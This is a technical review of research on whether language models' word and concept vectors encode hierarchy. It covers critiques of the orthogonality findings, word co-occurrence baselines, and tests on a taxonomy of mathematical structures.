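Adding the first contrast typically multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, and on average it favors neither mammals nor reptiles. It still changes the odds for individual pairs, and one standard deviation (1.22) multiplies or divides the odds of a particular mammal against a particular reptile by 3.4. In whitened coordinates, the difference between two random vocabulary words has a standard deviation of about 1.41 along any direction, so mammals and reptiles scatter nearly as much along the plant-to-animal direction as random words do.

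The large numbers in the second column are harder to interpret, because Park and colleagues fitted these vectors to complete lists and then measured the effect on the same words. This can produce a large effect even for random lists. Whitened vectors in Gemma have an average squared length of 2,048. If we take two lists of 100 random words each and use plain averages as concept vectors, the contrast between them changes the log odds for those words by about $\sqrt{2 \times 2048/100} = 6.4$, which is more than the 5.13 for plant to animal. With 1,000 words in each list, the figure drops to 2.0, so the 5.13 is impressive only if the plant and animal lists are long. The measurement also involves no text, since the change in log odds is the same for every final state. It describes the geometry of the unembedding vectors but doesn't show whether the model moves along these directions when it processes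 a sentence.

### The same geometry from nonsense

Park and colleagues first presented the work at a 2024 workshop, without the controls in the table of cosines. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the right angles and simplices come from whitening in a space with thousands of dimensions and would appear for any concepts. This objection first appeared in a blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, and the fuller version appeared at the same 2025 conference as Park and colleagues' final paper.

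They reran the original code on new word lists. One set consisted of emotions, and another had five nonsense categories, each containing roughly 100 unrelated things. The plots for the nonsense categories looked much like those for animals, with the same right angles and simplices. Replacing Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones also gave similar plots for the animal categories.

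Nearly any set of concept vectors forms a simplex in 2,048 dimensions, because three random points almost never lie on one line and four almost never lie in one plane. A plot of the words used for fitting will also show tight clusters at the corners, even for unrelated words. Finding a vector that has the same dot product with each of 100 words means solving 100 equations in 2,048 unknowns, which generally have a solution whatever the words are. One commenter on the blog post drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again got simplices, but their corners were closer to the center than those for animals. The distance of the corners from the center may therefore carry information that the shape does not, but held-out words would be a better test than either.

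The emotion plots are weaker evidence against the theory. Golechha and colleagues found that words for joy scored around zero on the sadness vector, and argued that opposites should score below zero. But the theory gives zero to every word outside a category, so joyful words should score zero for sadness, as "table" and "chair" do. In an October 2024 reply to the post, Kiho Park pointed out that the plot didn't use a vector for joy. He estimated one from the critics' list and found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and of 0.68 between sadness and the difference of the two. The 0.22 fits the idea that both vectors contain a shared emotion component. The 0.68 is far from a right angle, but the theory doesn't predict a right angle here because sadness is not the parent of joy. Golechha and colleagues still have a practical complaint that pushing a model away from sadness in these coordinates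 doesn't push it toward joy, which limits the use of such vectors for steering.

Their most instructive argument is a made-up language with six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are all at right angles and have length one. Declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and d, e and f to be "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". These categories mean nothing, yet Golechha and colleagues state that all the relations in the theory hold for them. They define the blegg vector as the sum of its tokens, and with that definition the first relation fails:

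$$(a+b+c)^\top\left(a - (a+b+c)\right) = 1 - 3 = -2.$$

The corresponding cosine is −0.82, nowhere near zero. With the average in place of the sum, the relation does hold:

$$\left(\tfrac{a+b+c}{3}\right)^\top\left(a - \tfrac{a+b+c}{3}\right) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0.$$

The average is also the right choice under Park and colleagues' rule for lengths, because each blegg's dot product with the average equals the average's squared length (both are 1/3). For the sum, the dot product is 1 and the squared length is 3. Relations that involve only a difference between siblings, such as lant minus nant, hold with either definition. (Six vectors with an average of zero can't all be at right angles. After centering, each pair has a cosine of −0.2, but the average still gives zero for the first relation.) The mistake affects only the length of one vector, so the objection that a meaningless hierarchy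 can pass the test exactly still holds.

The cosine in this example is zero because the token a appears in both the child's vector and the parent's. Park and colleagues give the same explanation for their shuffled vectors. They consider a nonsense child {dog, sandwich, running} whose parent adds France, scientist and diamond, and show that plain averages of nearly perpendicular vectors must give a cosine near zero as long as the parent's list contains the child's. The two sides therefore agree that, when the lists are complete, a cosine of zero is not evidence that the model has learned a taxonomy.

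### What the 70 percent samples add

Separate samples interfere with this mechanism. Suppose the sample for blegg happens to leave out a. The parent's vector is then the average of b and c, while the child's is still a, and the cosine falls from 0 to −0.58. In a real vocabulary the effect is milder, because each sample omits only some of the words. Let $p$ be the fraction of each list that we sample and $f$ the child's share of its parent's words. For plain averages of perpendicular vectors of equal length, the expected cosine is approximately

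$$-\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{1/f + 1 - 2p}}.$$

With complete lists, $p$ is 1 and the result is zero. With 70 percent samples and a child half as large as its parent, the result is −0.24, close to what Park and colleagues found for shuffled vectors. The trained vectors stayed near zero in the same test. This was possible because the words of a real category share a component, so different samples of mammal words give nearly the same mammal vector. Random words don't share one, so their average changes with every sample.

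The critique therefore accounts for the result on complete lists but not for the result on samples. In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, the critics acknowledged that the new shuffling controls were much better, although the 2025 version still concludes that the geometry is trivial. The samples don't settle everything in favor of Park and colleagues either, because about 70 percent of the words in the child's sample are also in the parent's. Samples with no words in common would be a stricter test. For random vectors, the expected cosines would be about:

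| Child's share of the parent's words | Complete lists | Separate 70 percent samples | No words in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0 | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| One quarter | 0 | −0.16 | −0.45 |
| One tenth | 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

The control is therefore weakest when a child concept has far fewer words than its parent, and a single average over all 593 noun concepts hides this weakness. If a child has a tenth of its parent's words, random vectors give a value only 0.10 from zero, so a near-zero value from a trained model is not much better than chance.

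A common component also doesn't require a mechanism dedicated to hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* found the same pattern, again with 70 percent samples, in vectors built only from a fitted model of how often words occur together.

### How to interpret the cosine

A cosine of zero between $\bar\ell_{\text{parent}}$ and $\bar\ell_{\text{child}} - \bar\ell_{\text{parent}}$ means that $\bar\ell_{\text{parent}}^\top \bar\ell_{\text{child}}$ equals the squared length of the parent's vector. When the concept vectors are plain averages, the child's words then score the same on the parent's vector, on average, as the parent's words do. For example, mammals score as high on the animal vector as animals in general. If the two samples of words are separate, this equality is not automatic, and it is relevant to whether the child's members definitely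 belong to the parent category. With scores scaled so that the parent's words average 1, a category of marginal members would score below 1 and make the cosine negative. However, the test constrains only averages. Individual mammals could score anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 without affecting the result, as long as their average stayed at 1, and the test does not check whether any non-animals score in the same range.

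The usual worry about high dimensions, that everything is nearly at right angles to everything else, applies less directly than it seems to. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between parent and child, and let $k$ be the length of the parent's vector divided by that of the child's. Then

$$\cos\left(\bar\ell_{\text{child}} - \bar\ell_{\text{parent}},\ \bar\ell_{\text{parent}}\right) = \frac{\rho - k}{\sqrt{1 + k^2 - 2\rho k}}.$$

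For vectors of equal length, this reduces to $-\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, the form Gangloff gives. Two unrelated vectors have $\rho$ near zero, so the result is about −0.71. This is because subtracting the parent from a perpendicular child of the same length leaves a vector at 135 degrees to the parent. Near-perpendicular concept vectors of equal length therefore fail the test badly. The result is zero only when the cosine between parent and child is exactly $k$, which requires substantial overlap.

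Lengths change this baseline a great deal:

| Parent's length divided by child's | Test result if the two are unrelated | Cosine of parent with child needed for zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.71 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.89 | impossible |

If a parent vector is one fifth as long as the vector of an unrelated child, the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference is only about 0.20 away from zero. Averaging word vectors can produce such length ratios by itself. The length of an average of $N$ random vectors shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a parent with 25 times as many words as its child will have a vector one fifth as long if the words have nothing in common. Vectors for real categories shrink less, because averaging doesn't cancel the component their words share, but broad concepts should still tend to have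 shorter vectors than narrow ones.

This weakens the random-parent control. A true parent has at least as many words as its child, while a random concept often has fewer and so probably has a longer vector. In the table, a longer vector pushes the result further below zero even when the candidate parent is unrelated to the child. Some of the large gap between true and random parents may therefore reflect vector length rather than meaning. A fairer control would replace each parent with an unrelated concept whose vector has the same length, and would estimate parent and child from different words.

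Researchers should report the ratio of lengths and the plain cosine between parent and child next to the test result, since a value of −0.2 could come from an unrelated pair with a short parent or from a closely related pair of similar length. If the lengths are equal, the result is −0.2 only when the cosine is 0.92. When Gangloff applied the same estimator to mathematical concepts, true parents gave −0.67 to −0.68 and random ones gave −0.70, which are very close to the value the formula gives for unrelated vectors of equal length.

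## Checking how much word statistics already explain

Shuffled vectors are an easy baseline to beat because they contain no information about meaning. Word statistics, which are counts of how often words occur and how often they occur together, contain a lot of it and can be computed without a neural network. If vectors made from these counts do as well as a language model's vectors on a test for hierarchy, the test hasn't shown that the model has learned more than which words tend to appear together. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart give a mathematical reason to expect tree-like geometry from counts alone, then look for the same geometry in Gemma 2B.

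### From counts to vectors

Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$ in a body of text, and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other. If words appeared independently, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The theory measures the departure from independence with the matrix

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)}.$$

An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, −2 if they never occur together, and close to 2 if they occur together far more often than chance predicts. If they occur together 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, the entry is 0.57.

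Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, connect this matrix to word vectors. Word2vec adjusts its vectors so that words found together get a large dot product and randomly paired words get a small one. The paper replaces word2vec's training objective with a simpler approximation and proves that training then amounts to finding vectors whose dot products match the entries of $M$ as closely as possible. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of $M$. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when we multiply it by $M$, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word,

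$$W_{i\mu} = \phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{\lambda_\mu},$$

where $\phi_{i\mu}$ is word $i$'s entry in eigenvector $\mu$ and $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue. A model with 200-dimensional vectors keeps the 200 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

So word vectors can be computed from the counts without any training. On Wikipedia text, these vectors solved 66.3 percent of a standard set of analogies (France is to Paris as Japan is to what?), against 68.0 percent for word2vec. When the matrix instead held the better-known pointwise mutual information, $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, the vectors solved only 8.4 percent, because this measure approaches minus infinity for pairs of words that rarely occur together and the fit uses most of its capacity on those pairs. Karkada and colleagues also found that training learns the eigenvectors one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue.

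### Why the vectors should follow the tree

Nava and Wyart assume that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. Specifically, they assume that, apart from noise, which they ignore, $M_{ij}$ equals a positive function $f(d)$ that decreases with each additional step, where $d$ is the number of steps between the two words. They also assume a regular tree in which every node above the bottom level has two children and all branches are equally long. The proofs extend to trees with more children per node, as long as all nodes on a level have the same number. WordNet's branches are irregular, and they treat these irregularities as deviations from the ideal tree.

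To check the assumption about distance, they counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart in the English Wikipedia of November 2023, giving closer pairs more weight. They then sampled 5,000 pairs at each WordNet distance from 0 to 6. The average value of $M$ fell roughly exponentially, and the best fit was

$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}.$$

The table gives the values for a small tree in which organism divides into plant and animal, plant into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish.

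| Steps | $f(d)$ | Occurrence together, relative to chance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.967 | about 120 times | bird and bird |
| 1 | 0.572 | 1.80 times | bird and animal |
| 2 | 0.166 | 1.18 times | bird and fish, bird and organism |
| 3 | 0.048 | 1.05 times | bird and plant |
| 4 | 0.014 | 1.01 times | bird and flower |

Most of the signal is in the first two steps. The decline also appears among pairs whose closest common ancestor lies at the same depth, so it isn't a side effect of comparing specific words with general ones. But the curve shows averages, and individual pairs can be far from it, as "dog" and "bone" surely are. Nava and Wyart's error bars show the precision of each average, not how much the pairs vary.

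Two theorems follow from these assumptions. The first describes the eigenvectors. Some have the same value for every word at a given level of the hierarchy, such as flower, tree, bird and fish. Each of the others belongs to one node, has opposite values on the two branches below that node, and is zero for every word outside those branches. The proof uses symmetry. Any word outside the animal branch is equally far from bird and fish, so if bird and fish have opposite values, their effects on that word cancel.

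The second theorem orders the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the same sign for all words and varies only by level. Among the rest, the strongest contrast at each node is positive on one whole branch and negative on the other, and its eigenvalue is at least as large at a high node as at a low one. The leading eigenvectors therefore separate broad classes before narrow ones. Since word2vec-like training learns directions with large eigenvalues first, it should separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Andrew Saxe and colleagues had earlier derived the same order for networks trained on labeled examples.

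### The eigenvalues of a seven-word tree

The fitted curve is enough to calculate everything for the organism tree. For the contrast between bird and fish, give bird the value 1, fish −1 and every other word 0, and multiply this list by $M$. Bird's new value is $f(0) - f(2)$, and fish's is the same with a minus sign. Animal gets $f(1) - f(1) = 0$, and the remaining words also get zero. The list has kept its proportions, so it is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is

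$$f(0) - f(2) = 1.967 - 0.166 = 1.80.$$

The contrast between flower and tree has the same eigenvalue.

The contrast between plants and animals takes two unknowns. Give plant the value $a$, flower and tree the value $b$, the animal branch the same values with a minus sign, and organism zero. Multiplying by $M$ turns plant's value into

$$\left(f(0)-f(2)\right)a + 2\left(f(1)-f(3)\right)b$$

and flower's into

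$$\left(f(1)-f(3)\right)a + \left(f(0)+f(2)-2f(4)\right)b.$$

If we use the rescaled unknowns $\sqrt2\,a$ and $2b$, which makes the problem symmetric, the multiplication becomes the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} f(0)-f(2) & \sqrt2\,(f(1)-f(3)) \\ \sqrt2\,(f(1)-f(3)) & f(0)+f(2)-2f(4)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.801 & 0.741 \\ 0.741 & 2.105 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its larger eigenvalue is

$$\frac{1.801+2.105}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{2.105-1.801}{2}\right)^2 + 0.741^2} = 1.953 + 0.756 = 2.71.$$

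The matching unit eigenvector has entries of 0.45 for plant, 0.39 for flower and tree, −0.45 for animal, and −0.39 for bird and fish. A similar calculation with one unknown per level gives a leading eigenvalue of 3.47. All seven eigenvalues are 3.47, 2.71, 1.80, 1.80, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06.

If the seven words were unrelated, all seven eigenvalues would be 1.967. Relatedness raises the eigenvalues for the broad directions and lowers the one for the contrast between bird and fish, because words that share a lot differ less. The first two directions account for 45 percent of the total, compared with 29 percent for unrelated words, so even the idealized tree is a fairly mild departure from no structure.

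The list also shows which parts of the pattern should survive noise. The plant-animal eigenvalue is well separated from its neighbors, by 0.76 on one side and 0.91 on the other. The two lower contrasts have identical eigenvalues, so any mixture of bird against fish with flower against tree is an equally good eigenvector. The next eigenvalue, 1.73, is close enough that small fluctuations can mix in its eigenvector too. So in real data we should expect a clean split between plants and animals, but not a separate direction for every split below it.

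### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart tested these predictions on 11,735 WordNet nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. They assigned each word to one sense. If a concept had several parents, they kept the one that placed it deepest in the hierarchy. They removed concepts that had no usable word and attached their children to the nearest remaining ancestor, so one step in their tree can skip several levels of WordNet.

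They drew binary subtrees from this tree, each with three levels below the root and 15 words in total. They used up to 5,000 subtrees per root, drawn so that every possible subtree of a given root was equally likely. Only 21 concepts had enough descendants to serve as roots. For each subtree, they compared the dot products that the fitted curve predicts with those of two sets of actual vectors. One set was the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. The other was what they call word2vec embeddings, which they computed from the top 2,048 eigenvectors of $M$ rather than by training.

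Because the lower splits mix so easily, comparing eigenvectors one by one would be misleading. The alignment measure compares the spaces that the top $k$ eigenvectors span:

$$g(k) = \frac1k \left\lVert U_k^\top V_k \right\rVert_F^2,$$

where the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the top $k$ eigenvectors of the actual and the predicted dot products, and the double bars with the subscript $F$, once squared, mean the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if the two spaces coincide. If the actual vectors matched the prediction's first direction but had something unrelated in place of the plant-animal split, $g(2)$ would be 0.5. Two random spaces give $k/15$ on average. Adding up the excess over $k/15$ for all $k$ from 1 to 15 produces a single score per subtree, with a maximum of 7.

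One shuffled baseline, the global shuffle, reassigns vectors to words at random across the whole vocabulary. The other, the within-tree shuffle, keeps the same 15 vectors but puts them in random positions in the tree. The within-tree shuffle is the better control because 15 related words may share a common component that matches the first predicted direction wherever they are placed in the tree.

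Both word2vec and Gemma aligned with the prediction substantially better than the global shuffle did, for subtrees under organism, under cognition and across the 21 roots. They also aligned better than the within-tree shuffle. With subtrees of only seven words, the number of possible roots rose to 144, and most of them still scored above the within-tree baseline. Results were similar with a different decay formula and with unwhitened Gemma vectors.

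The word2vec result is the less surprising of the two, since the curve and the vectors come from the same matrix. It shows that individual subtrees follow the average closely enough for the pattern to hold. Gemma's vectors were not used to fit the curve, so the prediction could easily have failed for them. Yet a formula with two constants, fitted to Wikipedia counts, predicts a good part of how Gemma arranges these words. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that simplified models of next-token prediction resemble word2vec mathematically, which is one theoretical reason to expect this result.

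Nava and Wyart also tested one middle layer each of Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, using single words such as "Animal" as input. They found alignment above the baselines but well below that of the unembedding vectors. The weaker result may come from testing only one layer per model and no sentences. Still, the strong evidence from a language model is limited to the unembedding vectors of one small model.

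### Reproducing the parent and child cosine

Nava and Wyart ran Park and colleagues' test of hierarchical orthogonality on artificial vectors whose dot products follow the same curve, $f(d)$, using the version with separate 70 percent samples. The cosines were concentrated near zero, as for Gemma, though with more spread. Random parents and shuffled vectors gave cosines clearly away from zero. Words left out of the fitting also scored higher on their own concept's vector than random words did. Even without noise, the angle in the co-occurrence model is only approximately 90 degrees, unlike in Park and colleagues' theory.

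A weakness of this reproduction is that the taxonomy is already built into the artificial vectors, which come from the fitted curve and WordNet's distances rather than the counts for individual pairs. The experiment shows that the near-zero cosines would follow if co-occurrence depended only on distance in the tree. Vectors made from the actual Wikipedia counts, where "dog" is also close to "leash", would allow a more direct comparison with Gemma, but the experiment doesn't show how close to zero their cosines would be.

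### What follows for claims about hierarchy

The tree-like geometry is stronger than in shuffled controls and appears in vectors from two quite different sources. It is not by itself evidence of a mechanism for hierarchy, because pairwise co-occurrence counts are enough to produce most of it. These counts can produce linear separation between categories as well as closeness within them. In the seven-word example, the second eigenvector gives every plant word one sign and every animal word the other, so even a linear probe that separates plants from animals perfectly might be detecting only co-occurrence.

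Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that this organization may be useful for function but is not driven by it. Their results don't establish the second claim. Even if counts are sufficient to produce the pattern, training could also favor it because it helps with prediction. A model may well use a structure that it got from simple statistics, and testing whether Gemma does would require interventions.

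The co-occurrence model also lacks distinctions that a discrete ontology needs. It gives bird the same similarity to fish, a sibling, as to organism, an ancestor, because both are two steps away. And since $P_{ij} = P_{ji}$, the counts treat the two members of a pair alike. Consistent with this, Gangloff found that word statistics capture the distance between mathematical concepts but not which one includes the other. If a language model reliably showed the direction of inclusion, this theory wouldn't explain it.

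Researchers have traced several kinds of structure, including hierarchy, to word co-occurrence counts. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) assume that words have yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, which affect their contexts independently. They use this assumption to derive the well-known result that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) do the same for continuous attributes. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and this alone arranges the twelve months in a circle, both in word vectors and in language models. Both papers named hierarchy as a case still to be explained.

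In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) generalize the argument to other symmetries, including those of musical chords in Bach's chorales. They also measure how much of the matrix the assumed symmetry accounts for, which the hierarchy work leaves open. For the chords, they replaced each entry with the average over all pairs that are equivalent under the symmetry, and this simplified matrix explained 82 percent of the variation in the original. The same check for a taxonomy would replace each entry with the average over all pairs at the same WordNet distance. If the simplified matrix explained only a small share of the variation, the tree would be one weak influence among many on the counts.

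Deleting the obvious sentences doesn't remove the information. Karkada and colleagues erased all counts of one month occurring with another, and the months still formed a circle, because "December" still occurs with "ski" and "August" with "beach". Analogies survive similar deletions. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, a vocabulary with ten attributes has 1,024 words. The important eigenvalues grow in proportion to the vocabulary size, while erasing all pairs that differ in a single attribute changes the matrix by an amount that grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size, which is 32 here. By the same reasoning, removing every sentence that mentions both "dog" and "mammal" would probably leave their vectors close, since both words would still occur with "fur" and "litter".

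### How to run a word-statistics baseline

Anyone who claims to have found a hierarchy in a model's word vectors can run the following comparison, which needs little computing power.

1. Take exactly the words from the language-model test, with the same rule for ambiguous words.
2. Count how often each pair occurs together in a large corpus. Nava and Wyart used a window of 16 words, weighted each pair by 16 divided by its distance, and never counted pairs across article boundaries. This took about 48 hours on a machine with an Apple M4 chip.
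3. Compute $M$ from the counts, and keep as many eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues as the model's vectors have entries. Negative eigenvalues do occur in practice, but no set of ordinary vectors can reproduce them. With 10,000 words, building and factorizing the matrix took Karkada and colleagues about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.
4. Put both sets of vectors through the same test, with the same whitening, estimator, word samples and shuffled controls. Use the actual counts, because a curve fitted to WordNet distances already contains the taxonomy.
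5. Report the difference between the two scores, with an uncertainty range that comes from resampling whole concepts. Pairs that share a word are not independent, so resampling single pairs would make the range too narrow.
6. Score separately the pairs on which the counts and the taxonomy disagree. "Dog" and "leash" occur together often but are not related by kind, while "dog" and "whale" are both mammals and seldom share a sentence.

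Gangloff built the baseline from weighted word counts of the same texts given to the model, because the model's internal representations depend on the whole text and one fixed vector per word is the wrong comparison. Gangloff then removed from the model's measurements whatever the counts could predict.

If the baseline matches the model, the test provides no evidence for anything beyond co-occurrence, however treelike the plots look. If the model does better, the reason may only be that it was trained on more text. Gemma 2B learned from three trillion tokens, whereas Wikipedia has only a few billion words, so the baseline's counts may be less accurate, especially for rare words such as the names of individual species. Repeating the comparison with a larger corpus, or only on frequent words, tests this explanation by showing whether the gap shrinks. If the gap stays the same and is widest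 on pairs such as "dog" and "whale", it is much harder to attribute to word statistics.

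## Testing whether a representation shows which concept includes the other

Distances between vectors, like word statistics, don't depend on the order of the two concepts. So even if these distances correlate perfectly with the number of steps between concepts in WordNet, they can't show which concept includes the other.

The dot product of two vectors is the same in either order, so a test that uses only dot products and vector lengths can distinguish two concepts only by length. Some methods treat length as a sign of generality. A probe can also treat the first concept differently from the second. But probes also learn shortcuts, and whether a test detects them depends on which concept pairs it uses.

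### Pairs that expose shortcuts

The two most important shortcuts are answering yes whenever two concepts are closely related and answering yes whenever the second concept is broader than the first.

| Question | Correct answer | Closeness shortcut | Generality shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a dog a kind of animal? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is an animal a kind of dog? | no | yes | no |
| Is a dog a kind of plant? | no | no | yes |
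| Is a bat a kind of bird? | no | yes | yes |

Reversing a pair, as in the second row, detects the closeness shortcut but not the generality shortcut. The question about the bat detects both. This question is a near miss, in which the thing (bat) belongs to the concept's parent (animal) but not to the concept itself (bird).

A third kind of test suits measures that give a score instead of a yes or no. It compares a concept's ancestors (its parent, its parent's parent and so on) with unrelated concepts the same number of steps away. In the small tree of organisms, for example, bird is two steps from organism, which includes it, and two steps from fish, which doesn't. If a measure tracks inclusion, organism should get the higher score.

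The generality shortcut misled earlier research on word pairs. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) explains that a classifier trained on pairs such as (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal) may learn only that "animal" is a typical parent, and then accept any word paired with it. According to *Relations such as Hypernymy* (2016), Levy and colleagues showed in 2015, on five data sets, that such classifiers were predicting how typical the second word was as a parent. In *HyperLex* (2016), which collects human ratings of how far one thing is a kind of another, people rated (plant, animal) at 0.13, while two trained regression models predicted 6.95 and 7.39.

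The usual remedy is to use different words for training and testing, so the classifier can't memorize "animal". *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) suggests this may not be enough, because a classifier can still learn which regions of the vector space contain typical parents. A test therefore needs near misses even if none of its words appeared in training.

### An exact taxonomy from mathematics

Gangloff ran all three kinds of test on mathematical concepts. The taxonomy is an inclusion graph of 101 structures, such as group, ring and metric space. One structure links to another if every instance of the first is also an instance of the second. For example, field links to ring because every field is a ring. The graph leaves out links that follow from other links. Twenty-two of the structures have more than one parent, so the graph isn't a tree.

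To get concept vectors, Gangloff had Llama 3.1 8B write up to 90 short texts about each concept without naming it, although 38 percent of the texts named it anyway. Four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters then read the texts. Three of them were small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector for concept $c$ is a difference between two averages,

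$$v_c = \mu_c - \bar\mu,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average representation at the last token of the texts about $c$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of $\mu$ over all concepts. The next step is to measure how strongly texts about one concept express another:

$$r(c \to c') = \frac{v_c^\top v_{c'}}{s_{c'}}.$$

Here $s_{c'}$ is the average score that texts about $c'$ get on the vector for $c'$. Each text is scored on a version of the vector computed without it, because including it would raise its score. The ratio is 1 if texts about $c$ score as high on $c'$ as texts about $c'$ do, and 0 if they score no higher than the average text. Hierarchical orthogonality would require a ratio of 1 between every structure and each of its ancestors.

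Gangloff derives two scores from this ratio, and chance is 0.5 for both. Containment is the matched-distance test. It is the share of comparisons in which a structure has a higher ratio with an ancestor than an unrelated pair at the same distance has. Directionality is the share of ancestor pairs in which the texts about the narrower structure score higher on the broader one than the other way around. The tests used 97 structures and 520 ancestor pairs. These are the results for layer 16, with 95 percent intervals:

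| Source of vectors | Containment | Directionality |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.55 (0.43 to 0.66) | 0.56 (0.47 to 0.65) |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.50 (0.38 to 0.63) | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.66) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.51 (0.39 to 0.64) | 0.57 (0.49 to 0.65) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.64) | 0.54 (0.45 to 0.62) |
| Word statistics | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.62) | 0.47 (0.38 to 0.58) |

Every interval includes chance, and the same was true at layers 12 and 20. Without matching for distance, the ratio ranks parents above unrelated structures in 90 percent of comparisons for R1-Qwen-7B. That figure reflects only closeness, not hierarchy, because most unrelated structures are far away in the graph.

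The study rules out a strong preference for ancestors at longer distances, but its intervals are wide enough to allow a weak one. In R1-Qwen-7B, the average ratio was slightly higher for ancestors than for unrelated structures at every distance reported: 0.42 against 0.37 at three steps, 0.34 against 0.22 at four and 0.26 against 0.18 at five. The containment test also can't cover direct parents, because any two structures one step apart are parent and child, so there are no unrelated pairs for comparison.

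The directionality score essentially compares only the lengths of the concept vectors. The ratios $r(c \to c')$ and $r(c' \to c)$ have the same numerator, so when it is positive, the larger ratio is the one with the smaller denominator. The quantity $s_c$ is essentially the squared length of the concept vector, corrected for noise. The score therefore tests whether broader structures have shorter vectors, which is not reliably the case.

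The results held when Gangloff used Wikipedia articles instead of generated texts, and also after excluding texts that named an ancestor. Another possibility was that narrowing a concept always moves its vector in a characteristic direction. For example, requiring inverses turns a monoid into a group and a semiring into a ring, so the two steps might be parallel. Across 21 such pairs of steps, the average cosine was only 0.03 to 0.06. Using word statistics gave a higher average, 0.17.

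### Why hierarchical orthogonality fails here

Gangloff's test with Park and colleagues' estimator covered 32 structures and 120 ancestor pairs in two of the models. The cosines were almost the same for true parents (−0.67 to −0.68) as for random concepts (−0.70). If the concept vectors have equal lengths, these values imply a cosine between parent and child of only 0.08 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for unrelated concepts.

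This result may not contradict the near-zero values in Gemma, because the two measurements differ in several ways. Park and colleagues used the unembedding vectors of single tokens, while Gangloff used middle-layer representations of whole texts about concepts whose names often have several tokens. Park and colleagues' samples for parent and child also had many words in common, which moves the cosine toward zero even for random vectors, whereas Gangloff's sets of texts about groups and about abelian groups don't overlap. A component common to parent and child should still move the cosine toward zero, but noise may hide this effect because there are at most 90 texts per concept and thousands of whitened dimensions.

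The ratio $r$ is more informative here because it corrects for noise. It averaged 0.72 to 0.85 between a structure and its parent, and 0.52 to 0.59 between a structure and an ancestor two steps up. So texts about a structure express its parent, but less strongly than hierarchical orthogonality requires, and the shortfall grows with distance. These vectors were not whitened, so the figures don't refute Park and colleagues' result for word vectors, but they show that it doesn't hold for every reasonable way of building a concept vector.

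### Membership and near misses

The same models contain much more information about inclusion than these vectors show. To find it, Gangloff looked at whether particular objects belong to particular structures. For example, the integers under addition form an abelian group, a group in which the order of combining two elements doesn't matter. The six ways of rearranging three objects, known as $S_3$, are a near miss because they form a group but the order does matter.

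The test used 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c", of which 264 were about near misses. A linear probe predicted whether each statement was true from the representation at its last token. The probe was trained on statements about all structures except the one under test, so it couldn't memorize that structure's members. On statements about members and near misses, it ranked true statements above false ones in about 85 percent of comparisons for R1-Qwen-7B and 98 percent for R1-Qwen-32B. A probe on word counts got 20 percent under the same conditions.

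Gangloff also checked that the probe wasn't relying on the object alone, since some objects belong to more structures than others. When averaging removed the information about the structure, the score fell to between 41 and 43 percent, below chance. In another check, the probe compared a member and a near miss for the same structure, such as the integers and $S_3$ for abelian group. It got 66 to 68 of 72 comparisons right on the smaller model and all 72 on the larger one.

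This is strong evidence that the models distinguish a structure from its parent, but it comes from only 18 objects, all of them textbook examples. $S_3$ is the standard first example of a group that isn't abelian, so that fact probably appears many times in the models' training data. Also, the probe tests whether an object belongs to a structure, which isn't quite the same as testing whether one structure includes another.

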